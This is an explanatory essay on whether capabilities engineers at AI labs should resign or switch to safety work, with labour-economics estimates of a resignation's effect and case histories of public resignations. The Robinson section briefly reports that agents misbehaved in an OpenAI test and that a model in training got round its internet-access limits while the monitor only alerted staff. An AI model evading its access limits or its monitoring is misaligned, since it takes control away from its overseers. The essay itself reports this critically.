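# Should capabilities engineers at AI labs be persuaded to leave, or to turn their work toward safety?

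## The choice facing capabilities engineers and those who advise them

A capabilities engineer is a researcher or engineer at a frontier lab who mainly works to make AI systems able to do more. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people, including current and former employees of these companies, believe that this work endangers everyone and that engineers should stop doing it. Others share the fear but want the engineers to stay and make their companies safer.

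### The work and the worry

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a model. Engineers train a neural network to predict an enormous body of text and other data. They choose and clean the data, try out changes to the network's design, and run small experiments to forecast whether a very expensive run will be worth the money. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers build the tasks and the scoring. Training infrastructure is the software and hardware that keep many thousands of chips busy on one run. An engineer who gets a tenth more useful computation out of the same chips has in effect given the company a tenth more chips.

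Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety work is research or engineering whose main effect is to reduce the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. It includes alignment research (getting a system to pursue what people intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a network), and security against model theft. We classify work by its main effect rather than by the team's name because making a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product.

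Capabilities jobs differ in how much they speed up AI progress. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, ranks scaling up models highest, treats better designs and data as possibly substantial contributors, and ranks fine-tuning and applications lower. This ranking dates from an August 2024 update, and reinforcement learning has become much more important since then, so the ranking probably understates what engineers contribute after pretraining.

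Joe Benton, until recently a safety researcher at Anthropic, warns that AI companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves, and that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any living person, with drives that diverge from ours and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) adds that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). If something like this is right, an engineer who brings the next model forward by a month also leaves one month less to prepare.

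Many engineers don't believe that AI could cause human extinction, or believe a much milder version of the claim. One respectable view is that AI will be a revolution on the scale of the internet or industrialisation, but won't replace everything people do for some time yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that even at Anthropic, which recruits people who take the danger seriously, he spoke to staff and found that many think the remaining problems are ordinary engineering problems that good execution will solve. People also quit for reasons other than fear of extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. By Mowshowitz's account, he is not especially worried about extinction and left because the company was careless with more mundane risks.

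### Five courses

An engineer who takes the worry seriously has five options. The useful way to compare them is by counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if the engineer takes an option and what would have happened otherwise.

The simplest option is to leave the industry. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Leaving takes a skilled person away from the lab without adding anyone to safety research.

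An engineer who leaves for a safety job elsewhere also adds to safety work. Benton went to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He was already a safety researcher, though, so an engineer who has spent five years on chip utilisation may find the move harder. According to 80,000 Hours, government institutes, nonprofits and academic groups now offer many more safety jobs than they used to.

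Engineers can also transfer to a safety team at the same company, which gives them access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators than an outsider can get. 80,000 Hours thinks that people in such roles can reduce risk even if their employer as a whole is increasing it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that advises against joining a frontier lab at all, disputes this. It argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning systems smarter than people, that one more researcher won't improve the odds much, and that contracts might keep any important insight inside the company.

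An engineer can also stay in the job and turn the work toward safety. Someone who builds reinforcement-learning tasks might work on catching models that cheat on them, and someone in infrastructure might build better monitoring of what agents do. This option is the least disruptive, but it is also the easiest to fool oneself about, since nearly any project at a lab can be described as helping safety.

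The last option is to stay and try to influence colleagues and managers. In the 2023 version of the career review, 80,000 Hours warned that junior staff will not sway many specific decisions, but said that a good employee can become part of an organisation's "conscience" and that criticism carries more weight from a high performer. It therefore advised spending almost all of one's working time on doing the job well. This poses no conflict for a safety researcher, but a capabilities engineer who follows the advice has to keep doing the disputed work, and do it well, in order to be heard.

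Engineers who stay also risk value drift, a gradual change in convictions caused by surroundings and incentives rather than arguments. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against working at frontier labs for this reason. Because of the pay, some employees stay after they think they should have left.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He was interested in how the two affect each other, which they do in opposite directions.

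A credible threat to leave strengthens voice, because managers pay more attention to complaints from people who could easily leave and would be missed. But the first people to leave tend to be those who cared most about the decline and would have complained most, so actual departures can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries. The state covered the losses, and without those customers' complaints the service stayed as bad as before.

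Researchers at frontier labs have unusual leverage because they can threaten to leave. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander, argued in November 2026 that skilled researchers are scarce, and that if a dozen of the best threatened to quit, the company would want to negotiate whatever the law said. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes a similar point from outside the labs. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he contends that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, because hiring and keeping people would then get harder. Both points depend on some staff being prepared to leave. An engineer who would never resign has less influence than one who might, and his manager can probably tell which he is.

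When a worried employee resigns, the remaining staff are a little less worried on average. But Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't always get a person away from the harm, because some organisations' output affects everybody. An engineer who resigns from a lab still has to live with whatever it builds, unlike a customer who can escape a bad railway by no longer using it. In such cases, he thought, the real choice is between speaking out from within and resigning in protest to speak out from outside. Most of the people now urging engineers to quit have this kind of public resignation in mind.

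### Who does the persuading

Colleagues have the best access to capabilities engineers, and some have recently spoken publicly. Fortune reported that after Coxon resigned, Hubinger, Benton and another Anthropic safety researcher, Samuel Marks, used X to back the substance of his warning. Former staff, the next group, include Coxon himself, who called on those still at the companies to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

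Career advisers reach people earlier, often before they take the job, and their advice has grown blunter. Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside the companies and sometimes to quit and speak up. Forum writers appeal to lab staff directly, though not always well. *Do you work at an AI lab?* asks its readers to resign, and one commenter on the post found such appeals irritating because they include claims about the listener's state of mind that are often false.

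Campaigners mostly make demands of AI companies rather than asking engineers to resign. In March 2026, StopTheRace.ai protested outside company offices in San Francisco to demand that each company commit to stopping if every other company did, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) explained beforehand. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended.

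### From recruitment to "it's complicated"

Before 2025 the debate was mostly about recruitment. People on AI safety forums proposed a systematic effort to move capabilities researchers into safety through one-to-one conversations, training for newcomers who would then train others, and a campaign to make safety the more prestigious field. Critics replied that there were hundreds of thousands of AI researchers and engineers, that several eminent ones had already spent many hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced, and that the safety field had too few mentors to take in large numbers of people. Defenders answered that perhaps a thousand people really advance the frontier, few enough to talk to individually.

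One objection from that period still matters. It assumes that each doubling of effort in a field produces about the same amount of progress. If a hundred people move from a capabilities field of ten thousand to a safety field of three hundred, the first shrinks by one per cent and the second grows by a third. On that assumption, nearly all the benefit of the switch comes from the added safety research. This favours moving to safety work over just quitting, provided the engineer is competent at the new work.

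80,000 Hours's verdict on taking capabilities roles was "it's complicated". For an accompanying article, it asked 22 people with informed and differing views whether someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should be open to such roles. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. 80,000 Hours kept its verdict when it updated the text in August 2024, but it became more skeptical of the roles. In 2023 it guessed that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, "will not be harmful, and could be beneficial", and it counted the chance to shape a lab's approach among the advantages. In the update it wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of all roles at these companies seemed likely to speed up the technology, and that hoping to influence a company's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

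The updated review advises, as a rule of thumb, against work that has speeding up AI progress as a primary effect. It allows exceptions because a slowdown now might let computing power accumulate, making later progress more sudden and dangerous, and because an unusually responsible company that moves fast might keep less careful ones out of the lead. The review gives little weight to replaceability, the degree to which others would do the work of someone who leaves. 80,000 Hours point out that the company had a reason to pick this candidate over the next one, and that high salaries suggest talent is scarce.

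### The quarrel of autumn 2026

By Fortune's count, Coxon's resignation was at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the frontier labs since 2023, and it made a career question public. By early November, Scott Alexander thought the pressure to quit had gone too far. His essay "Against SURA" coined the name "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" for the position he opposed. Under SURA, as he describes it, every employee who takes alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. The position includes parallel demands on companies and countries.

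Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarizes Alexander's argument, which starts from two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, which Alexander prefers and supports. Plan C covers what happens if there is no pause, and under it survival depends on the leading companies being full of people who care about alignment. He thinks Plan A will probably fail, so a large share of the futures that go well depend on Plan C. Mass resignations by employees worried about AI would wreck Plan C, he argues, and he doubts they would even help Plan A. The argument resembles Hirschman's railway example, in which the customers most likely to press for improvement left.

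Alexander's reasoning supports staying only for engineers who have grounds to believe that they work for a careful company. If the hope is that careful companies stay ahead of careless ones, a capabilities engineer at a careless company does some good by leaving it, or by moving to a careful one.

Zvi granted that the futures that depend on Plan C were Alexander's strongest point, but he rejected most of the rest. He argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that "someone else will do it" is not one. He also argued that people who quit and raise the alarm do raise awareness. He thought a modest number of them might well help under both plans, even if every concerned engineer quitting would not. He also denied that there was any consensus for SURA to oppose.

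In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that a company that pauses need not fire anyone or stay paused forever. It can stop capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if no one else pauses. Management would then be the one to reassign capabilities engineers. Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than a pause, because keeping the promise would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

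Late in the month Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum and a long-standing admirer of Alexander, joined the critics. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) wrote that Plan C has a gentler tone than open jingoism about winning the race, but that the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". Both, he argued, say that we are the good guys, so we should accelerate. Alexander replied that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* to attack its analogies.

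Much of this depends on how long a lead the careful company would have to use for safety work. Alexander told one critic, Oliver Habryka, that a really good version of Plan C had a better than 90% chance of working. Habryka found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. The lead may be even shorter. According to CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, Anthropic is on course to have less than a month. If so, the case for staying in a capabilities job to protect that lead is weak, and an engineer would need another reason to stay.

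Soon afterwards, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the argument had not settled whether employees should "quit in protest, or stay and fight", but that it had put him in touch with organisers on each side. He pointed those inclined to stay to the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and the idea of a union, and those inclined to leave or blow the whistle to Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers legal advice. He urged both groups to hurry, because AI systems could begin to make the researchers obsolete as soon as the following year, and they would lose their bargaining power along with their jobs.

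## How much one departure slows a lab

When a capabilities engineer resigns, the lab usually finds a replacement, perhaps by offering higher pay, so it loses less than one person's work. How much less depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay.

### The net loss of staff

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many extra jobs result when one more person joins an occupation. In a competitive labour market, the number is between zero and one. By the same reasoning, one resignation reduces the number of jobs in the occupation by between zero and one.

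The elasticity of demand for labour is the percentage by which employers cut their staff when pay rises by 1%. Call its size e_D. The elasticity of supply, e_S, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows when pay rises by 1%. Now suppose that one of L researchers withdraws from the market. Employers are one person short, so they bid pay up by some small fraction p. At the higher pay they want e_D × L × p fewer researchers, and e_S × L × p new people come forward. The bidding stops when the two adjustments together close the gap of one person:

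e_D × L × p + e_S × L × p = 1

It follows that L × p = 1/(e_S + e_D). The workforce ends up smaller by the number of posts that employers gave up, which was e_D × L × p. So:

**net loss of staff per leaver = e_D/(e_S + e_D)**

If the two elasticities are equal, each departure reduces the lab's staff by half a person. If slightly better pay attracts many newcomers, e_S is large and the loss is close to zero. If nobody else can do the work at any price, e_S is zero and the lab loses a whole person. A departure therefore matters more when the skills are scarce. But 80,000 Hours also points out that employers who rely on specialised skills find it hard to do without them, which makes e_D small as well and reduces the loss. With e_D = 0.3 and e_S = 0.1, for instance, the loss is three-quarters of a person.

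For the most specialised jobs, 80,000 Hours would not use supply and demand curves. Some employers hire everyone who clears a very high bar and leave the remaining posts empty. When someone leaves such an employer, the next good candidate doesn't fill the gap, because the employer would have hired that candidate anyway, so it ends up with nearly one fewer worker. By contrast, when someone drops out before the start at a medical school with a fixed number of places and a waiting list, the next person on the list takes the place.

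The formula gives the average effect of one resignation on pay, which is too small for anyone at a lab to notice. Most resignations don't change pay at all, but occasionally one leads an employer to raise an offer or drop a position. If a thousand departures would move the market, one departure has, on average, a thousandth of that effect.

An engineer will struggle to find the right elasticities for their own job. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how readily nurses come to a particular hospital when it pays more. One put the elasticity of supply between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other put it at 0.1. With e_D = 1, those figures give a net loss of between a fifth and nine-tenths of a nurse. Borrowing a figure from another occupation isn't safe either. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) models a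 labour market in which the elasticity of supply differs between occupations. It makes sense to try several values and see which conclusions hold across them.

The effect of a departure also depends on whether the engineer wants to slow one lab or the whole industry. A lab can poach from its rivals, so the supply of researchers to a single company responds strongly to what it pays. If OpenAI refills a post with somebody from Google DeepMind, OpenAI loses very little and DeepMind has a post to fill. The industry as a whole can refill the post only by hiring somebody from outside, such as a physicist or a new graduate. For the overall pace of AI, the relevant elasticity of supply is therefore the industry's, which is lower and implies a larger effect from each departure.

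### A worked example

We illustrate with a hypothetical lab of 1,000 equally productive researchers, which we treat as the whole market. We assume that e_D = 1, e_S = 0.5, and research output rises by 0.5% for each 1% increase in labour.

When one researcher leaves, the lab's net loss is 1/(0.5 + 1), or two-thirds of a person, which is 0.067% of the staff. Research output falls by half that percentage, or 0.033%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the lab loses about three hours of progress for each year the researcher stays away.

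Now suppose the person who leaves was twenty times as productive as a typical colleague. If the lab can replace that output as easily as anyone else's, the loss is twenty times as large, or nearly two and a half days a year. But it probably can't, and if no comparable person is available, the lab loses the whole contribution and the loss rises to more than three and a half days.

Easy replacement shrinks the effect in the same way. With e_S = 4, the net loss is a fifth of a person and the lab loses about 53 minutes a year. A value that high might fit a capable engineer with common skills in a city where many similar engineers would like the job.

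An engineer who leaves for a rival lab is still in the labor market, so once both labs have adjusted their hiring, their combined staff is the same size as before, and the only loss is some disruption. If the rival is smaller, the move could speed up progress. In a lab of 200 researchers, one more person is 0.5% of the staff, which on the same assumptions adds about 22 hours of progress a year before that lab cuts back its other hiring. Whether those hours matter depends on how close the smaller lab is to the frontier and on what the newcomer already knows about how the old employer trains its models.

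Senior people can also found a rival lab. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, four prominent Google researchers (Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le) started a lab called Discovery Loop. FutureSearch cites non-compete periods of six to twelve months as one reason new labs hire slowly. When an engineer sits out such a period, the industry loses up to a year of their work, which may be the largest direct slowdown from a move between labs.

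Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates very roughly that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be about 300 people. If an ordinary engineer's departure causes a delay of three hours, or 0.033% of a year, those 300 people gain a tenth of a researcher's year between them. If the engineer instead became a competent safety researcher, the field would gain a whole researcher's year, ten times as much. So what an ordinary engineer does next matters far more than the delay caused by leaving.

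A star engineer's departure, by contrast, withdraws twenty people's worth of output and gives the safety field about two extra researcher-years, which is more than an average safety researcher adds. Someone who is brilliant at training large models but would be mediocre at alignment could therefore do more good by stopping than by switching. Both comparisons assume that slowing one lab by three hours delays the danger by three hours, which overstates the benefit of slowing down if a rival is just behind. On the other hand, they understate the benefit by leaving out how delay helps legislators, regulators and everyone else who has to prepare.

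The figure of 0.5% more output for 1% more labour is also somewhat doubtful, because research at a frontier lab needs chips as well as people. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments. When a researcher leaves, colleagues use the chips for their own experiments. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, after it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

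Spending gives a crude check on the figure. In a simple model of production, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of total cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the same period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the same filing. Personnel made up 26% of the two combined. Using 0.26 instead of 0.5 cuts the three hours to an hour and a half. The check is crude because much of the computing serves customers and many of the staff don't do research.

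A given percentage increase in researchers may also speed up progress less in a larger lab. Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that people can divide, coordinate and recombine research only up to a point. Standard models instead assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. If he is right, one departure from an already crowded lab would slow it less than the example assumes.

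### Headcount, pay and turnover

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' account of its filing. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gives an estimate of more than 2,500, but the company's own number should take precedence. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times story based on unnamed sources.

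These totals include more than research staff. OpenAI's planned hires included people in product development and sales as well as research. By mid-November the two companies also employed some 800 engineers who work inside customers' businesses, according to a Barron's count in Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. An engineer redoing the example for their own lab would get a better estimate by counting only the people who do similar work, because dividing by the whole staff would understate the effect of the departure.

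Anthropic's pay suggests that skilled people are scarce. Its personnel cost was about $322,000 per employee in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of that was stock, so the figure depends on how investors valued the company and is only a rough guide to what a replacement would ask for. Base salaries are a slightly better guide. The Free Press Journal reports a range of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, along with more than 600 open roles, and quotes the company's filing as calling competition for qualified people "exceptionally intense". A company that pays this much and still has hundreds of vacancies may well be hiring everyone who meets its standard. In that case, the net loss from a departure is closer to one engineer than to half of one, at least in the roles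 it struggles to fill. But a company growing this fast would have many open roles even if qualified people were easy to find.

Neither press reports of Anthropic's filing nor OpenAI's figures include a staff turnover rate. Andrew Benson, the head of Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up (reported in Vietnamese in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*). The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Rapid hiring, rather than departures, explains the short tenure. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its present staff joined within the following 21 months.

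Growth on this scale means more than 200 extra people a month, or about one every three and a half hours. Anthropic would have hired nearly all of them anyway, so a resignation can still leave it with fewer staff than it would otherwise have had, even if its headcount recovers the same day.

### Who remains

So far the example treats researchers as interchangeable, but people who resign over safety worry about it more than most of their colleagues do. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 researchers worry about catastrophic risk and 50 of them leave. If the lab refills every post and one in ten of the replacements shares the worry, it will have 155 concerned researchers, and their share will have fallen from 20% to 15.5%.

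If the lab refills every post with equally good people, it doesn't slow down. With the earlier elasticities, it refills only a third of the posts, so its staff shrinks by about 33, it loses about six days of progress a year, and the concerned share of its staff falls to 15.7%. The replacements' views make little difference. Even if they were concerned as often as the old staff, the share would still fall to 16%, because most of the drop comes from the 50 people leaving.

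People who argue against quitting point out that the lab becomes less than 2% slower but loses about a quarter of the people who would object when something goes wrong. If this repeats over several years and across several labs, they argue, the companies at the frontier will have lost nearly everyone who cares about safety. They expect those companies to disclose fewer incidents, cover up problems more readily, and stop supporting regulation.

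I think the arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out any value a concerned researcher has after leaving the lab.

The effect of quitting also includes what the person does afterward. Supporters of quitting argue that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, did more good by leaving than he could have done by staying. Much of that good would have to come through publicity. Whether leaving does more good than staying also depends on the company, since objections from within achieve little once managers have stopped listening.

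Because one departure slows the lab so little directly, the alternatives don't have to achieve much to beat it. A delay of three hours a year is equivalent, on average, to a one-in-eight chance each year of delaying the lab by a day. A worried researcher with better odds than that of causing such a delay from the inside does more by staying than their absence would, and the same test applies to what they could achieve from the outside. Someone who counts towards the 20% but keeps their worries to themselves and does the job well passes neither test, and only speeds up the lab's research.

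Growth also lowers the share of researchers who are worried, probably by more than resignations do. If the lab of 1,000 keeps all 200 of its worried researchers and hires another 1,000 people, of whom one in ten is worried, the share falls to 15%. That is slightly worse than losing 50 worried researchers, and Anthropic has much more than doubled in size. Whom a company hires may therefore matter more to its character than who leaves. Anthropic seems to screen for this. According to The Free Press Journal, Axios reported that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, but an applicant who wants the job can guess the right answer.

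### When AI systems do much of the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true at the frontier labs. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had done less than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day on agents, up from near zero in February, according to Willison (2026), who describes OpenAI's chart. He guesses that the steep climb from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that this spending has been doubling roughly every month.

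Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic published its figures in a document meant to sell shares. The figures also measure activity rather than progress, and an engineer who produces 45 times as much code is certainly not contributing 45 times as much to the next model. OpenAI concedes that code is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these metrics. It used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and its "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure.

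But if an agent's workday were as good as a person's, and the agents kept working no matter who left, the lab of 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 4,100. One departure would then slow it by about 43 minutes a year instead of three hours. If the agents instead depend on people to direct them, each departure also removes 3.1 agents' worth of useful work, and the delay is back to three hours. It could be longer still, because human direction may become the main limit on progress as agents make everything else plentiful. If 1% more human labour then raised output by 0.8%, one departure would slow the lab by nearly five hours a year.

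OpenAI's evidence mostly supports the second picture, for now. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention over half the time, and very little of what they produced was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

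But the same evidence suggests that some engineers already matter less. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An engineer who was mainly valuable for that kind of help is closer to the 43-minute case. Someone who decides which ideas go into the next big training run is closer to the five-hour case, or well beyond it if they are much better at this than their colleagues. Use of agents is very uneven. A researcher at the 90th percentile spends more than $7,000 a day on them, over ten times the median, although heavy spending doesn't prove that someone is important.

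The second picture may not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that this could make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work. If the labs succeed, the few people who still direct the research will lose their importance too, and a resignation that would delay a lab by several days in 2026 might hardly delay it at all two years later.

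## What public resignations have changed

One resignation slows a large lab's progress by only a few hours a year, so most of the case for leaving depends on what the person does afterwards. People who favour quitting in public argue that a warning gets more attention when it comes from someone who has just quit. Enough researchers have now done this that the claim can be compared with what happened next.

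Most of the people who have publicly resigned from AI labs were not capabilities engineers. When a safety researcher quits, the company loses safety work, so the resignation helps overall only if the public warning does more good than that work would have. When a capabilities engineer quits, the only loss to safety is their influence inside the company, so the same publicity has a larger net benefit.

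### Joseph Rotblat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up the attempt, and he asked to go home.

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project quietly. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. The official reason was worry about his wife, who was still in Poland. His departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb about seven months later. He published his full account, "Leaving the Bomb Project", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985.

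Rotblat's influence came from decades of public work. He signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto against nuclear war in 1955, and two years later he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists could discuss arms control in private. Pugwash often gets some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with him.

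Leaving the Manhattan Project early gave Rotblat moral authority, but others who stayed did similar work. Eugene Rabinowitch remained on the project through the war, then co-founded the *Bulletin* and, like Rotblat, helped found Pugwash. Rotblat's career is therefore good evidence that campaigning is useful, but much weaker evidence that resigning is.

### Kokotajlo and Leike, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. He left in April 2024, writing online that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Few people noticed until the press reported that he had put most of his family's wealth at risk by refusing to promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company then dropped that demand from its exit contracts.

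A year later Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and people lose control of them. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read it. Kokotajlo could hardly have published it while working at OpenAI, so it exists largely because he left. Any effect on policy is harder to find, since the Trump administration continued to oppose AI regulation.

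According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Jacob Coxon, a colleague, took note when Kokotajlo and other members of OpenAI's safety team left, but he kept working on pretraining for more than two years.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. By the end of the month, it had also set up a board safety committee, and Leike had joined Anthropic. That summer, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its promise to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety.

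Leike's resignation caused only part of this. His co-lead Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, resigned the same week, and the dispute over the company's exit contracts became public within days. The most certain effect of Leike's resignation was that he, a leading alignment researcher, moved from OpenAI to a rival lab.

### Sharma, Hitzig and Robinson, 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. His letter warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Gizmodo made fun of the letter for leaving the danger mostly undefined, and of a footnote that sent readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". The letter drew about a million views in two days, but there is no sign that it changed anything at Anthropic or in any legislature.

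Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week with a narrower complaint. In a *New York Times* essay, she argued that people had told ChatGPT their most private worries and that advertising in it would give the company reasons to exploit them. She suggested other ways to pay for free access, and independent oversight of how the company used people's data. OpenAI had just begun testing the advertisements and did not call off the test.

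Before Robinson left OpenAI in October, his safety reports covered 12 frontier model launches and he helped write the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. His essay in *The Atlantic* argued that the company releases systems first and repairs its safeguards when something goes wrong, and that the mistakes are becoming too dangerous for this approach. He wanted AI labs to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where layers of protection keep one person's error from causing a disaster.

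He also gave an example from OpenAI, which tightened its controls after agents misbehaved in a test during the summer. A model in training still got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have stopped the run automatically, but it only alerted staff. 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, which carries a Bloomberg report in Bulgarian, describes the episode.

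According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson asked companies to make more use of the safety expertise that other industries already have. He also wanted researchers to find ways to ensure that much more capable systems will choose safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before anyone builds them. OpenAI replied that it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and that it was expanding its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. The summer's incidents had given it every reason to expand that work, regardless of Robinson.

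### Coxon's thread

Jacob Coxon is the clearest case of a capabilities engineer resigning publicly. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for people new to AI, and left Anthropic after only four months there. A former colleague told Hindustan Times that Coxon was a "normal researcher", and others did not know him as a campaigner. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had arranged to move to safety research only a week before he resigned, so he had barely tried the main alternative to leaving.

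An Anthropic researcher announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation of why they carry on. In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thinks Anthropic's staff do understand them, but that the company is locked in a race because it believes no rival would act as responsibly.

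Coxon thought this a bad reason to race. He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists, and that a private company shouldn't take that gamble on everyone's behalf. He was hopeful about agreements among American labs to control the pace, but he doubted that the world was on course to prevent a global race. Preventing one might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports this part of the thread in Croatian.

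He asked other researchers whether they would keep working quietly because the work was happening anyway, or "take this moment to call for different conditions". The appeal is milder than his own example, because researchers can call for different conditions without resigning.

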